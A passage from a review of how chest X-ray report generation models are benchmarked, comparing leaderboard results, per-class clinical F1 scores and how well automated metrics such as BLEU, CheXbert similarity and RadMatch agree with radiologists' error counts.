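| R2-LLM (2024) | 0.128 | 0.291 | 0.473 |
| EGMA (2024) | 0.132 | 0.307 | 0.475 |
| MambaXray-VL-L (2025) | 0.133 | 0.289 | 0.505 |
| SEI (2024) | 0.135 | 0.299 | 0.460 |
| MLRG (2025) | 0.158 | 0.320 | 0.505 |
| PriorRG (2026) | 0.175 | 0.324 | 0.511 |
| CoGaze (2026) | 0.175 | 0.326 | 0.525 |
| CheXLoc (2026) | 0.226 | 0.380 | 0.534 |

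Across published models, BLEU-4 and clinical F1 again mostly rise together, though selective publication may exaggerate the pattern. A new model that improved F1 but lowered BLEU-4 would be harder to publish, so such models are probably underrepresented.

Recent models have also improved more on BLEU-4 than on clinical F1. From R2-LLM to CheXLoc, BLEU-4 rose by 77% and micro F1 by 13%. CheXLoc beats CoGaze by 0.051 on BLEU-4 but by only 0.009 on F1. CheXLoc and PriorRG use the previous X-ray and the clinical notes when available, and CoGaze uses the notes. The test without clinical notes showed that this kind of information raises overlap more than accuracy.

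Some models have higher reported F1 scores under other rules: 0.603 for ARIVE, 0.581 for MAIRA-2, and 0.574 for HERO with uncertain labels left out. Their test reports and label rules differ, so these scores don't show which of the three is best.

Yang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, though a small one. They ran RadCarve and seven other systems on the same MIMIC-CXR images and gave each only the current frontal view:

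| System | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Micro F1, 14 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadCarve | 0.131 | 0.268 | 0.534 |
| RGRG | 0.127 | 0.264 | 0.497 |
| R2Gen-Mamba | 0.076 | 0.268 | 0.363 |
| ChEX | 0.074 | 0.213 | 0.481 |
| PriorRG | 0.050 | 0.215 | 0.512 |
| MAIRA-2, also locating its findings | 0.043 | 0.219 | 0.461 |
| CURE | 0.036 | 0.145 | 0.458 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.034 | 0.177 | 0.526 |

Across the eight models, the rank correlation between BLEU-4 and F1 is only 0.17. MAIRA-2 has the lowest BLEU-4 and the second-highest F1, while R2Gen-Mamba ties for the best ROUGE-L and has by far the lowest F1.

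Eight systems are too few for a firm conclusion, but differences in training data and inputs could explain the contrast with CXPMRG-Bench. The three systems with the highest BLEU-4 scores, RadCarve, RGRG and R2Gen-Mamba, all trained on the same Chest ImaGenome reports, from which the test references also come. The others are released models that were trained on other selections of reports or built for different inputs, so their wording differs. BLEU-4 therefore mostly measures how well a model has learned the test set's style in this comparison.

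### ReXrank

ReXrank is a public leaderboard that scores models the same way on several collections. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) describes its first challenge, which closed in March 2025. Eight new entries competed with 16 earlier models. The main test was ReXGradient, a collection of 10,000 studies from 67 American medical institutions. The collection is private, so entrants could not train on its reports.

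ReXrank doesn't use clinical F1. Its closest substitute is SembScore, which measures the similarity between CheXbert embeddings of the generated and reference reports. Its BLEU scores are BLEU-2, so they are higher than BLEU-4 scores would be.

| Model | BLEU-2, ReXGradient | SembScore, ReXGradient | BLEU-2, MIMIC-CXR | SembScore, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoERad-IU | 0.227 | 0.446 | 0.064 | 0.213 |
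| MedVersa | 0.210 | 0.498 | 0.209 | 0.466 |
| RadPhi3.5Vision | 0.209 | 0.488 | 0.223 | 0.431 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.205 | 0.462 | 0.088 | 0.339 |
| Libra | 0.176 | 0.474 | 0.246 | 0.405 |
| MoERad-MIMIC | 0.145 | 0.406 | 0.163 | 0.334 |
| CheXagent | 0.093 | 0.366 | 0.113 | 0.347 |
| GPT-4V | 0.075 | 0.337 | 0.068 | 0.214 |

Across all 24 models, the rank correlation between BLEU-2 and SembScore is 0.90 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.66 on ReXGradient. The correlation on MIMIC-CXR is high partly because models trained on IU X-ray scored poorly on both metrics there.

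MoERad-IU, which was trained on IU X-ray, has the best BLEU-2 score on ReXGradient but one of the worst on MIMIC-CXR. Its sister model, which was trained on MIMIC-CXR, shows the opposite pattern. IU X-ray consists largely of short reports on fairly healthy people, and that style seems to suit ReXGradient.

Separate results for normal and abnormal studies show what lies behind MoERad-IU's high score. The challenge used FineRadScore, a metric in which a language model lists the corrections that a report needs. These are the shares of ReXGradient reports with no clinically significant error:

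| Model | Normal studies | Abnormal studies |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 91.95% | 41.98% |
| MoERad-IU | 90.21% | 38.06% |
| MedVersa | 89.01% | 43.32% |

Every model did much worse on abnormal studies. Under a stricter standard, which also counts lesser errors that call for some action, only 11.70% of MedVersa's reports on abnormal studies were free of error. MoERad-IU had the highest BLEU on normal studies but ranked 13th by FineRadScore on abnormal ones. An average over a mostly normal collection can hide poor performance on abnormal studies.

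Rankings also varied between hospitals. Zhang and colleagues compared results at 30 sites. MAIRA-2 came first at eight and rarely fell below sixth, while MedVersa came first at several but 17th to 20th at others.

CheXLoc has since overtaken the challenge's entries on ReXrank's own metrics. On one of these, the inverse of RadCliQ (higher is better), CheXLoc scores 1.226 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 1.103 for MedVersa, the best model in the challenge. On ReXGradient it scores 1.520, compared with 1.018 for MoERad-IU. The ReXGradient lead is less impressive than it looks, because by then the dataset had an official training portion of 140,000 studies, which the CheXLoc team used.

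On IU X-ray, where CheXLoc had no such training, Liu and colleagues found that MedGemma 4B did slightly better than CheXLoc, with 1.132 against 1.073. MedVersa got a BLEU-2 of 0.000 in the same test, although ReXrank had measured 0.206 for it on a smaller sample of IU X-ray. The zero suggests that MedVersa produced hardly any usable text in the new setup, so it is weak evidence of how well the model reads X-rays.

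### Harrison.Rad 1.5, CheXOne and the general-purpose models

Harrison.Rad 1.5 is Harrison.ai's commercial model for X-rays of the whole body. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) compared it with other models on ReXGradient, without training any of them on that collection for the test. The "plus" version adds software that can use several models for one report. The judge score is Harrison.ai's own metric, in which a language model checks the findings and diagnoses.

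| Model | Judge score | CheXbert score | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | 73.0% | 0.471 | 0.039 | 0.179 |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 68.9% | 0.450 | 0.042 | 0.204 |
| CheXOne-Instruct | 66.6% | 0.530 | 0.108 | 0.277 |
| MAIRA-2 | 65.3% | 0.491 | 0.073 | 0.224 |
| CheXOne-Reasoning | 65.0% | 0.529 | 0.110 | 0.281 |
| MedGemma 4B | 61.0% | 0.476 | 0.070 | 0.243 |
| MedGemma 27B | 60.6% | 0.460 | 0.068 | 0.243 |
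| CheXagent | 42.0% | 0.336 | 0.020 | 0.126 |

The leading model depends on which clinical score is used. Harrison.Rad 1.5+ clearly has the highest judge score, though its BLEU is about a third of CheXOne's. The two versions of CheXOne are well ahead on the CheXbert score. Across the nine models in the full table, BLEU has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the CheXbert score and 0.08 with the judge score.

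Mall and colleagues trust the judge more, because the automated version of their metric is unreliable on the structured format of many ReXGradient references. On that version, MedGemma 4B comes first with 50.5% and Harrison.Rad 1.5+ is second to last with 43.1%. The argument about format is reasonable, but the company picked the metric on which its own product wins, so the result needs outside confirmation. On chest X-rays alone, this table doesn't establish that Harrison.Rad is better than CheXOne.

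The general-purpose models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are mostly missing from these comparisons. GPT-4V finished near the bottom of ReXrank, but it dates from 2023. Mall and colleagues tested newer general-purpose models on about 12,000 chest X-ray questions with fixed answers. GPT-5.4 got 77.5% right, close to Harrison.Rad 1.5 (79.0%) and CheXOne-Reasoning (77.6%). Gemini 3 Flash got 67.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.5%. As with the yes-or-no questions described earlier, these percentages can't be used in place of clinical F1.

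In its own comparison, dated May 2026, Harrison.ai also asked the models to draft reports. One patient had countless metastases in both lungs. From the image alone, Harrison.Rad 1.5+ identified the metastases, while all three general models suggested an infection such as pneumonia. With the patient's history added, Gemini and Claude recognised the cancer, but GPT-5.4 still wrote that the patient had pneumonia. Harrison.ai chose this case itself, so it shows a kind of mistake the models can make but not how often they make it.

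## Which of the 14 classes do models report correctly?

Report generators do best on medical devices, pleural effusions and enlarged hearts, which are common and usually easy to see. They miss most lung lesions, fractures and pneumonias. The average F1 depends mainly on the common classes, so it can look good even if a generator misses nearly all the rare findings.

### Scores for each class

The table starts with the 2019 program that Liu and colleagues trained with both rewards. They published precision for each class, but not F1. The middle columns come from *MAIRA-1* (2023), which describes MAIRA-2's predecessor and gives its results by class on 2,461 MIMIC-CXR test reports. The last column lists eight F1 scores for the 2025 model in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, which was tested on a different dataset, Stanford's CheXpert test set.

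| Class | Share of MIMIC-CXR test reports | 2019 program, precision | MAIRA-1, precision | MAIRA-1, recall | MAIRA-1, F1 | 2025 model, F1 (CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support Devices | 41% | 0.880 | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.930 |
| Lung Opacity | 38% | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.437 | 0.498 | 0.881 |
| Cardiomegaly | 37% | 0.704 | 0.617 | 0.663 | 0.640 | – |
| Pleural Effusion | 34% | 0.689 | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.689 | 0.711 |
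| Atelectasis | 28% | 0.521 | 0.433 | 0.394 | 0.413 | 0.672 |
| Edema | 18% | 0.000 | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.440 | – |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | 8% | 0.167 | 0.132 | 0.106 | 0.119 | – |
| No Finding | 6% | 0.405 | 0.316 | 0.491 | 0.386 | – |
| Lung Lesion | 6% | 0.000 | 0.301 | 0.136 | 0.188 | 0.471 |
| Fracture | 5% | 0.000 | 0.370 | 0.188 | 0.249 | 0.200 |
| Consolidation | 5% | 0.000 | 0.259 | 0.164 | 0.200 | – |
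| Pneumonia | 5% | 0.400 | 0.221 | 0.155 | 0.183 | – |
| Pleural Other | 3% | 0.000 | 0.237 | 0.108 | 0.147 | 0.222 |
| Pneumothorax | 2% | 0.098 | 0.342 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.571 |

A precision of zero means that the 2019 program either never reported the finding or was wrong every time. The six neural programs that Liu and colleagues tested never reported a fracture correctly. Copying the nearest patient's report had a precision of 0.059 for fractures, hardly better than guessing, since 3.8% of the test cases had a fracture.

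Precision on the common classes has barely changed since then, and MAIRA-1 is no more precise than the 2019 program on devices, effusions or enlarged hearts. Pooled over all 14 classes, its precision works out at 0.58, compared with 0.59 for the 2019 program. Recall is 0.53, up from 0.24, so the newer model reports more than twice the share of the findings that are present. Only about a seventh of the gain in recall comes from the five classes that the older program never got right. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different patients and label extractors.

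Progress on rare classes has also been uneven. *ChEX* (2024) reports an F1 of zero for its model on Fracture and Pleural Other, although the model scores higher than MAIRA-1 on Edema (0.548 against 0.440). The 2025 model's scores aren't directly comparable with the others, but it also scores far higher on Support Devices than on Fracture and Pleural Other.

### Why some classes are harder

How often a class appears explains most of the differences in how well models report it. Across the 14 classes, the rank correlation between MAIRA-1's F1 and the number of test cases is 0.75, or 0.94 without Enlarged Cardiomediastinum and Pneumothorax. The training data are just as uneven, with 68,273 positive labels for Atelectasis and 11,070 for Fracture according to *ORGAN* (2023).

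An experiment in *SURE-Med* (2025) suggests that how often a disease appears in the training data affects accuracy, apart from how hard the disease is to see. Weighting the classes in training to correct for their frequency more than doubled F1 on Pleural Other and Consolidation. It barely helped common classes such as Cardiomegaly and Support Devices, and slightly lowered F1 on some of them.

A disease can be common in one hospital and rare in another. Edema appears in 18% of the MIMIC-CXR reports above, but in only 0.19% of the Indian training data used in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023). On the Indian test images, the paper's model agreed with expert labels about as well as two radiologists did on enlarged hearts and effusions, but less well than either radiologist on edema.

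Many findings are far rarer than any of the 14 classes. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (Seibold, Jaus and colleagues, 2026) describes CheXTR, a program given thousands of names for findings. Ten of those names account for half of the findings in its training data. Names mentioned fewer than 1,000 times in the training reports make up 13% of the findings in the test reports, and CheXTR's recall on them was only about 5%.

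Size and contrast matter too. An enlarged heart or a large effusion takes up much of the image, and a pacemaker is bright metal. A rib fracture can be a thin line, and a rib can hide a small nodule. In MAIRA-1, macro F1 rose from 0.294 to 0.334 when a general image encoder that reads images at 336 pixels was replaced with one trained on X-rays at 518 pixels, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of higher resolution from that of training on X-rays.

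Other errors come from overlap between the classes. *MAIRA-2* (2024) arranges them in a partial hierarchy, in which edema, consolidation, lesions and atelectasis are all kinds of lung opacity, and pneumonia is a kind of consolidation. If a radiologist writes "consolidation at the right base" and a program writes "opacity" for the same patch, an extractor that labels only the words used will count a missed Consolidation and an invented Lung Opacity, so F1 is zero.

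This helps explain why models score so poorly on Enlarged Cardiomediastinum, given how often it appears. *MAIRA-1* points out that an enlarged heart should imply an enlarged cardiomediastinum, yet the extractor finds the first in 37% of reports and the second in only 8%. To score well, a model has to predict when a radiologist will mention the enlarged cardiomediastinum separately.

Pneumothorax is the other exception. It has the fewest cases, but MAIRA-1's F1 for it is middling. MAIRA-1 receives the reason for the examination when there is one, and that text may mention a suspected pneumothorax. ChEX and RGRG, which don't receive it, have F1 scores of only 0.176 and 0.159 for this class. MAIRA-1 is also a much larger model, so the extra text may not fully explain the difference.

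### How well could a perfect report score?

The label extractor also limits the score. *ChexFract* (2025) reports that the rule-based CheXpert labeler misses many fractures that radiologists clearly mention, and therefore uses GPT-4o to relabel the MIMIC-CXR test set.

CheXbert is better overall but still often misreads some classes. Suppose that its precision and recall for a class both equal its F1 against a radiologist's labels, and that a generated report gives all the right findings in different words. If the extractor's mistakes on the two texts are independent, the report's expected F1 is roughly the square of the extractor's:

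| Class | CheXbert's F1 | Rough F1 of a perfect but reworded report |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.940 | 0.88 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.928 | 0.86 |
| Lung Lesion | 0.664 | 0.44 |
| Pleural Other | 0.534 | 0.29 |

A word-for-word copy of the radiologist's report would still score 1, because the extractor would make the same mistakes on both texts. A program can therefore also raise its clinical F1 by using the radiologist's wording, at least in the classes where the extractor is inaccurate. MAIRA-1's score of 0.147 for Pleural Other is about half of this rough limit. Extractor errors explain little of the shortfall for Pneumothorax.

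Seibold and colleagues ran a related test on real reports. They took the findings from each radiologist's report and rewrote them with a fixed template. The rewritten reports scored 0.800 micro F1 and 0.750 macro F1. The extractor accounts for only part of the loss, because they filled the template with findings from the whole report but used only the findings section for scoring.

### What the averages hide

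Many papers separately score five classes that include Consolidation, which appears in only 5% of the test reports above, but not Lung Opacity, which appears in 38%. Tanno and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call these five the most prevalent in MIMIC-CXR. MAIRA-1's macro F1 is 0.477 over the five classes and 0.256 over the other seven kinds of finding.

Micro averaging hides even more. The precision, recall and number of cases in each class are enough to recalculate MAIRA-1's micro F1 under different assumptions. Seven kinds of finding each appear in fewer than 10% of the test reports: Enlarged Cardiomediastinum, Lung Lesion, Fracture, Consolidation, Pneumonia, Pleural Other and Pneumothorax. This is what would happen if the model stopped reporting all seven and changed nothing else:

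| Version of MAIRA-1 | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.557 | 0.386 |
| Never reports the seven rarer findings | 0.560 | 0.279 |

If MAIRA-1 stopped reporting collapsed lungs, tumours and broken ribs, its micro F1 would go up slightly, even though it would miss every case. When it reports one of these findings, it is right only about 25% of the time. Reporting a finding raises F1 only if the chance of being right is above 28%, which is half the current F1.

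The choice of average also changes which model ranks first. When Seibold and colleagues ran ten existing models on the same MIMIC-CXR studies, CheXOne had the highest micro F1 (0.592) but ranked fourth on macro F1 (0.339). CheXagent-2 had a slightly lower micro F1 (0.580) but the highest macro F1 (0.386).

The five-class and 14-class averages can also agree by coincidence. For the 2025 model in the first table, macro F1 is 0.606 over five classes and 0.60 over 14. The larger set adds very high scores for Support Devices and Lung Opacity, which offset the very low ones for Fracture and Pleural Other.

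### Pneumothorax and lung lesions

The five-class score excludes Pneumothorax and Lung Lesion, so a program could miss every case of both without lowering its score. Mondal and colleagues use a missed pneumothorax as the example of an immediate risk to the patient in the safety scale they developed with radiologists. A lung lesion such as a nodule can be an early cancer.

Pneumothoraces and lung lesions have little effect on the 14-class micro F1. MAIRA-1, which scored 0.557, found about 28 of the 55 pneumothoraces in its test set. With the same number of false alarms, it would have scored 0.553 if it had missed all 55 and 0.561 if it had found them all. It found only about 20 of 146 lung lesions, and finding the other 126 would have raised its score to 0.573.

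*MAIRA-1* suggests that the model could still help to confirm that there is no pneumothorax, for instance after staff insert a drain. When the model's report doesn't assert a pneumothorax, the radiologist's report agrees 98.9% of the time. But pneumothorax is rare in this test, and a program that never reported it would be right 97.8% of the time. The model therefore halves the risk of a miss, from about 2.2% to 1.1%, which is useful but a much smaller benefit than the 98.9% figure suggests.

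Results for newer models vary widely. Of the six models *CheXthought* (2026) compares on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, MedGemma 1.5 detected 88% of pneumothoraces, four detected between 8% and 42%, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a general model, detected none. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 26 cases, and they don't account for false alarms.

*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used chest CT as the reference for emergency patients. MAIRA-2 reported five of nine pneumothoraces, MedVersa four and MedGemma two. CT can show small pneumothoraces that are hard to see on an X-ray, so some of these misses may have been unavoidable. Nine cases are far too few to rank the models.

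Lung lesions are difficult for people to identify too. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) includes labels that annotators gave to 735 MIMIC-CXR cases using only the images. One annotator marked a lung lesion as present in 25 cases and uncertain in 82. Most clinical F1 scores count uncertain as no, so a program gets no credit for a justified "possible nodule".

### "No Finding" and "Support Devices"

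Because "No Finding" depends on the other classes, one mistake can count twice. If a patient's only abnormality is an effusion and the program reports a normal chest, micro F1 counts both a missed Pleural Effusion and a false "No Finding". A correct "No Finding" counts as a true positive, although the program has detected no disease.

The frequency of "No Finding" depends on which text the extractor reads. In MAIRA-1's test set, 21.7% of the studies are normal according to the dataset's own labels, but only 6% of the findings sections get the "No Finding" label. Much of the gap is probably because the dataset's labels come mainly from the impression, which often leaves out minor abnormalities that the findings section describes.

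In a healthier group of patients, the "No Finding" class alone can account for the whole average. Seibold and colleagues scored a fixed normal report on IU X-ray, and its micro F1 of 0.420 beat three of the ten models they tested, including CheXagent-2 (0.399). Its macro F1 was only 0.040, which corresponds to about 0.56 on "No Finding" and zero on the other 13 classes. On MIMIC-CXR, where few findings sections are free of abnormalities, the same report had a micro F1 of 0.037.

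"Support Devices" has the opposite effect and raises the scores of programs tested on very sick patients. It is the most common class in the MIMIC-CXR test above and has by far the highest F1. Without it, MAIRA-1's micro F1 falls from 0.557 to 0.494. Excluding "No Finding" as well gives 0.499, which is a better summary of how well the model reports disease.

The devices label doesn't distinguish one device from another, so a program can score high on it while naming the wrong ones. The 2019 program was more precise on this class than on any other, even though it had trouble with chest tubes and PICC lines.

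## Do these scores agree with radiologists' judgement?

The scores agree only partly with radiologists' judgement. When all the reports come from one hospital, radiologists usually count fewer errors in those with higher BLEU or CheXbert-based scores. But the match is loose, and it largely disappeared in a test with reports from six countries. Newer metrics, in which a language model compares the findings, come much closer to radiologists' counts, but they still depend on the reference report, which can leave out real findings. When radiologists rated the drafts of five programs, the programs with the clearest language made the most serious errors.

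### Six radiologists count errors

One way to test a metric is to check whether it ranks reports in the same order as radiologists do. Many researchers use ReXVal for this, a set of error counts from 2023. It pairs the impressions of 50 reports from the MIMIC-CXR test set with four candidate reports each. Six radiologists counted the errors in every candidate, sorted them into six types, such as a false finding, an omission or a wrong location, and marked each as clinically significant or not.

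The candidates in ReXVal are human-written reports from the training set. For each reference, ReXVal includes the training report that scores highest on each of four metrics. Each is called a metric-oracle, because a program that copies training reports can't score higher on that metric. If the metric is good, its metric-oracles should contain few errors. In one reference, for example, the radiologist described low lung volumes, crowded vessels and partial collapse at the base of both lungs. The report with the highest BERTScore mentioned the low volumes and the collapse, while the one with the highest RadGraph F1 mentioned only the low volumes.

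The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of reports and asks whether the metric and the radiologists put the two in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the same order. A tau of 0 means 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. These are the results for the 200 candidates:

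| Metric | Tau, all errors | Tau, significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | 0.459 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.459 | 0.445 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.457 | 0.418 |

CheXbert similarity compares what CheXbert extracts from the two reports for the 14 classes, so it is closely related to clinical F1. In this test it did no better than counting shared words.

The four metrics are probably too close to rank. The margins of error published with ReXVal are a few thousandths. But on the same 200 reports, Corbière and colleagues found a margin of about 0.05 in each direction for their own metric, RadMatch, which is wider than any gap in the column for all errors.

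The types of error differ more clearly. Reports chosen for a high BLEU score contained 0.81 false findings on average, compared with 0.43 for those chosen for a high RadGraph F1. This is unsurprising, because BLEU gives "no" the same weight as any other word. Reports chosen for CheXbert similarity put findings in the wrong place about twice as often as those chosen for BLEU (0.23 times per report against 0.11), presumably because CheXbert's 14 classes don't record location.

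ReXVal is also a rather easy test for BLEU. Radiologists at one hospital wrote both the references and the candidates, so both share a house style. The candidates also closely match the references and contain none of the repetition or contradictions that programs produce. When the ReXVal team scored five real programs, BLEU and RadGraph F1 ranked all five above a method that picks a training report at random. BERTScore and CheXbert similarity did not, although BERTScore had agreed best with the radiologists. Unless some of those programs were no better than a random report, a metric that agrees with radiologists on ReXVal can fail on generated text.

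### Metrics made for radiology reports

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, collected pairs of sentences that a good metric should be able to tell apart. Two of them are below, with BLEU-1 calculated as in the section on scores:

| Radiologist's words | Rewritten version | Clinically significant error? | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregularly marginated 3-cm mass in the lingula | Irregularly marginated 8-cm mass in the lingula | Yes | 0.86 |
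| New left retrocardiac opacity | New opacity behind the heart on the left side | No | 0.33 |

The first rewrite more than doubles the reported width of a tumour in the left lung, which could change the patient's treatment. The second only replaces a technical word with plain English. BLEU-1 is far higher for the first. Clinical F1 should score the second pair correctly, but it can't detect the error in the first pair because both versions describe a lung lesion.

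Several newer metrics look at more than shared words or 14 labels:

| Metric | What it does |
|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | Software turns each report into a graph of findings, body parts and the links between them. The score averages the F1 for the terms and the F1 for the links. |
| RadCliQ | A formula predicts how many errors radiologists would count, using the scores from several other metrics. |
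| GREEN | A language model lists the matched findings and counts the significant errors in six categories. |
| RadFact | A language model splits both reports into statements about single findings, then checks whether each one follows from the other report. |
| CRIMSON | A language model compares the abnormal findings, with weights for how much each matters and information about the patient. |
| RadMatch | A language model extracts the findings from both reports and matches them. Rules and a language model then grade the differences. |

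RadGraph F1 still depends partly on wording. Two terms match only if the words are the same, so "cardiomegaly" gets no credit when the radiologist wrote that the heart is enlarged.

The first version of RadCliQ combined just two scores. After rescaling each so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, the formula is:

predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × BLEU − 0.526 × RadGraph F1

The formula therefore predicts 1.6 errors for an average report and about 0.6 for one that is a standard deviation above average on both scores. Its predictions had a tau of 0.522 with the radiologists' counts, slightly above BERTScore's 0.500, but the researchers had fitted the formula to the same 200 reports. Reports from the best of the five programs had only 5.5% fewer predicted errors than reports picked at random.

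Corbière and colleagues illustrate RadMatch with a CT scan that a doctor ordered to rule out a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologist found no embolism but did find fluid in the lungs, fluid around both lungs and a slightly enlarged heart. The candidate report doesn't mention embolism, states that there is no fluid in the lungs and adds a finding of pneumonia. RadMatch counts these as three significant errors. Leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is the most serious, because that was the doctor's question. The candidate also calls the fluid around the right lung small rather than moderate, which RadMatch records as a minor difference. The two reports also differ on changes in a worn spine, but RadMatch treats that as routine and doesn't count it as a significant error.

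RadMatch matches findings before grading them, so it can treat "moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" as one disagreement. Otherwise the same mistake could count twice, as an omission and as an unsupported claim.

Corbière and colleagues tested it on four sets of reports that radiologists had marked up:

| Test set | Candidate reports | RadMatch's tau | Earlier metrics | Between radiologists |
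|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | 200 existing reports | 0.79 | 0.63 (GREEN), 0.65 (CRIMSON) | 0.81 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant errors | 624 reports from three programs | 0.52 | Below 0.26 | – |
| RadPref, significant errors | 200 reports | 0.63 | 0.53 (RadFact) | – |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 300 CT reports with planted errors | 0.45 | 0.35 (CRIMSON) | 0.40 |

On ReXVal, RadMatch puts about 90% of pairs in the same order as the radiologists, which is close to the radiologists' agreement with one another. On RadEvalExpert, the figure is only about 76%, although RadMatch's tau is more than double that of any earlier metric. RadEvalExpert is a better guide to how a metric will perform in practice, because its candidates come from real report generators.

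Missed findings matter most for the ranking on ReXVal. Counting only missed findings gives a tau of 0.73, and counting only unsupported claims gives 0.50. Adding the two counts gives 0.79.

RadMatch's separate steps do not explain its high agreement. When Corbière and colleagues asked the same language model, Gemma 4 31B, directly for the number of significant errors, its answers had a tau of 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on RadEvalExpert, both slightly higher than RadMatch's. The steps are still useful because they let a person look up each error and check it.

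Three radiologists checked RadMatch's results for 60 studies, 12 of them chest X-rays. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but agreed less often with its severity ratings. Of 100 errors that RadMatch had rated significant, they kept 75 at that rating and downgraded the rest, mostly to insignificant. They upgraded only 10 others. The error counts in the comparison with the normal template are therefore probably somewhat too high, though the ranking of programs may still be right.

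### How well do radiologists agree with each other?

Radiologists agree fairly well on which reports are bad, but much less on what is wrong with them. Li and colleagues used the six radiologists' error counts in ReXVal to calculate the average correlation between pairs of radiologists for each type of error. For the candidate reports with the highest BERTScore, the average correlation was 0.54 for significant false findings, 0.45 for significant omissions and 0.38 for significant errors of location. It was only 0.16 for insignificant false findings, and about zero for some other types of insignificant error.

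Li and colleagues conclude that a high correlation with these counts isn't enough to show that a metric is clinically reliable. That is a fair objection to claiming that a metric can distinguish a wrong location from a wrong severity. The objection is weaker for the totals, because adding up the error types cancels some of the disagreement.

The results on CT reports support the same conclusion. To build MetricEval-BodyCT, Corbière and colleagues had a language model plant errors in reports and intended every error to be clinically significant. Radiologists who didn't know where the errors were then read the reports. Of the errors they logged, they rated only 29% as significant. Two radiologists agreed with a tau of 0.69 on the total number of errors, but only 0.40 on the number of significant ones. RadMatch's tau of 0.45 on significant errors is therefore as good as a second radiologist's,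 but its tau of 0.53 on total errors is clearly worse.

### Reports from six countries

A metric may agree with radiologists at one hospital but not at another where they write differently. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 240 chest X-ray reports, 40 each from hospitals in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Australia, Germany and Lebanon. The Taiwanese reports are full of abbreviations such as "r/o" for "rule out", and the German ones were machine-translated, which left odd words such as "delineable".

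GPT-4 first rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR without changing its content. It then introduced errors into a few lines to create the candidate report. Banerjee and colleagues scored each candidate twice, once against the original report and once against the rewritten one. Both references have the same medical content, so a good metric should give the same score both times.

Only one of the seven metrics, FineRadScore, passed. It uses GPT-4 to count the lines that need correcting. At every hospital, the other six gave better scores when the reference was in the candidate's style. The effect was largest for BERTScore and BLEU and smallest for CheXbert similarity.

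A physician or radiology resident also counted the errors in each candidate. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation among the six hospitals, where a positive number means that the metric agrees with the human count:

| Metric | Against the original reports | Against the rewritten reports |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | −0.48 to −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.06 |
| BERTScore | −0.28 to 0.17 | −0.33 to 0.07 |
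| RadGraph F1 | −0.27 to 0.21 | −0.14 to 0.30 |
| RadCliQ, version 1 | −0.25 to 0.19 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
| CheXbert similarity | −0.06 to 0.45 | −0.10 to 0.36 |
| FineRadScore | 0.34 to 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.78 |

At all six hospitals, the candidates with more errors tended to have higher BLEU scores. One possible reason is that longer reports have more lines where GPT-4 can introduce errors, but still have plenty of matching text after it changes a few of them.

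With 40 reports per hospital, a correlation between about −0.3 and 0.3 could easily be chance, so we can learn little about any one hospital from most of the RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ correlations. BLEU's correlations were negative at every hospital and FineRadScore's were positive at every hospital, which is harder to attribute to chance. But FineRadScore had an advantage because it used GPT-4 to find errors that GPT-4 had inserted line by line.

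These results don't contradict the benchmark of 30 models on CheXpert Plus, where all the models had learned from one hospital's reports. A hospital comparing several ready-made programs on its own reports is in a different situation, and could first rewrite the references and drafts in one style. Doing so generally improved agreement in this experiment, though not for every metric at every hospital.

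### Real findings that count as errors

All these metrics treat the radiologist's report as the truth, so mentioning an abnormality that the radiologist left out counts as an error even if the abnormality is on the image.

*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* covers 478 emergency patients in Seoul who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day, so the X-ray reports can be checked against CT. CT showed a pleural effusion in 202 patients. The radiologists' X-ray reports mentioned 87 of these, and AIRead, a commercial program from the Korean company Soombit.ai, reported 138. The radiologists also reported seven effusions that CT did not show, and AIRead reported 22.

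AIRead reported 160 effusions, and CT confirmed 86% of them. The radiologists reported only 94, so at most 59% of AIRead's effusions could match a radiologist's report. If those reports were used as the reference, at least 51 of the real effusions AIRead reported would count as invented findings.

The gap is probably larger here than in American collections. Korean emergency reports in this study have a median length of five words, and a radiologist may see a little fluid and decide not to mention it. CT also shows some effusions that nobody could see on an X-ray. Still, a program can lose points on clinical F1 for correctly reporting findings on the X-ray that the radiologist left out of the reference report.

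### Clear language and correct findings

In the Seoul study, three chest radiologists rated each report's medical content, which fluency scores don't measure, and how well it read. For each patient, they saw the X-ray and six reports in random order, one written by a radiologist and five by programs, without knowing which was which.

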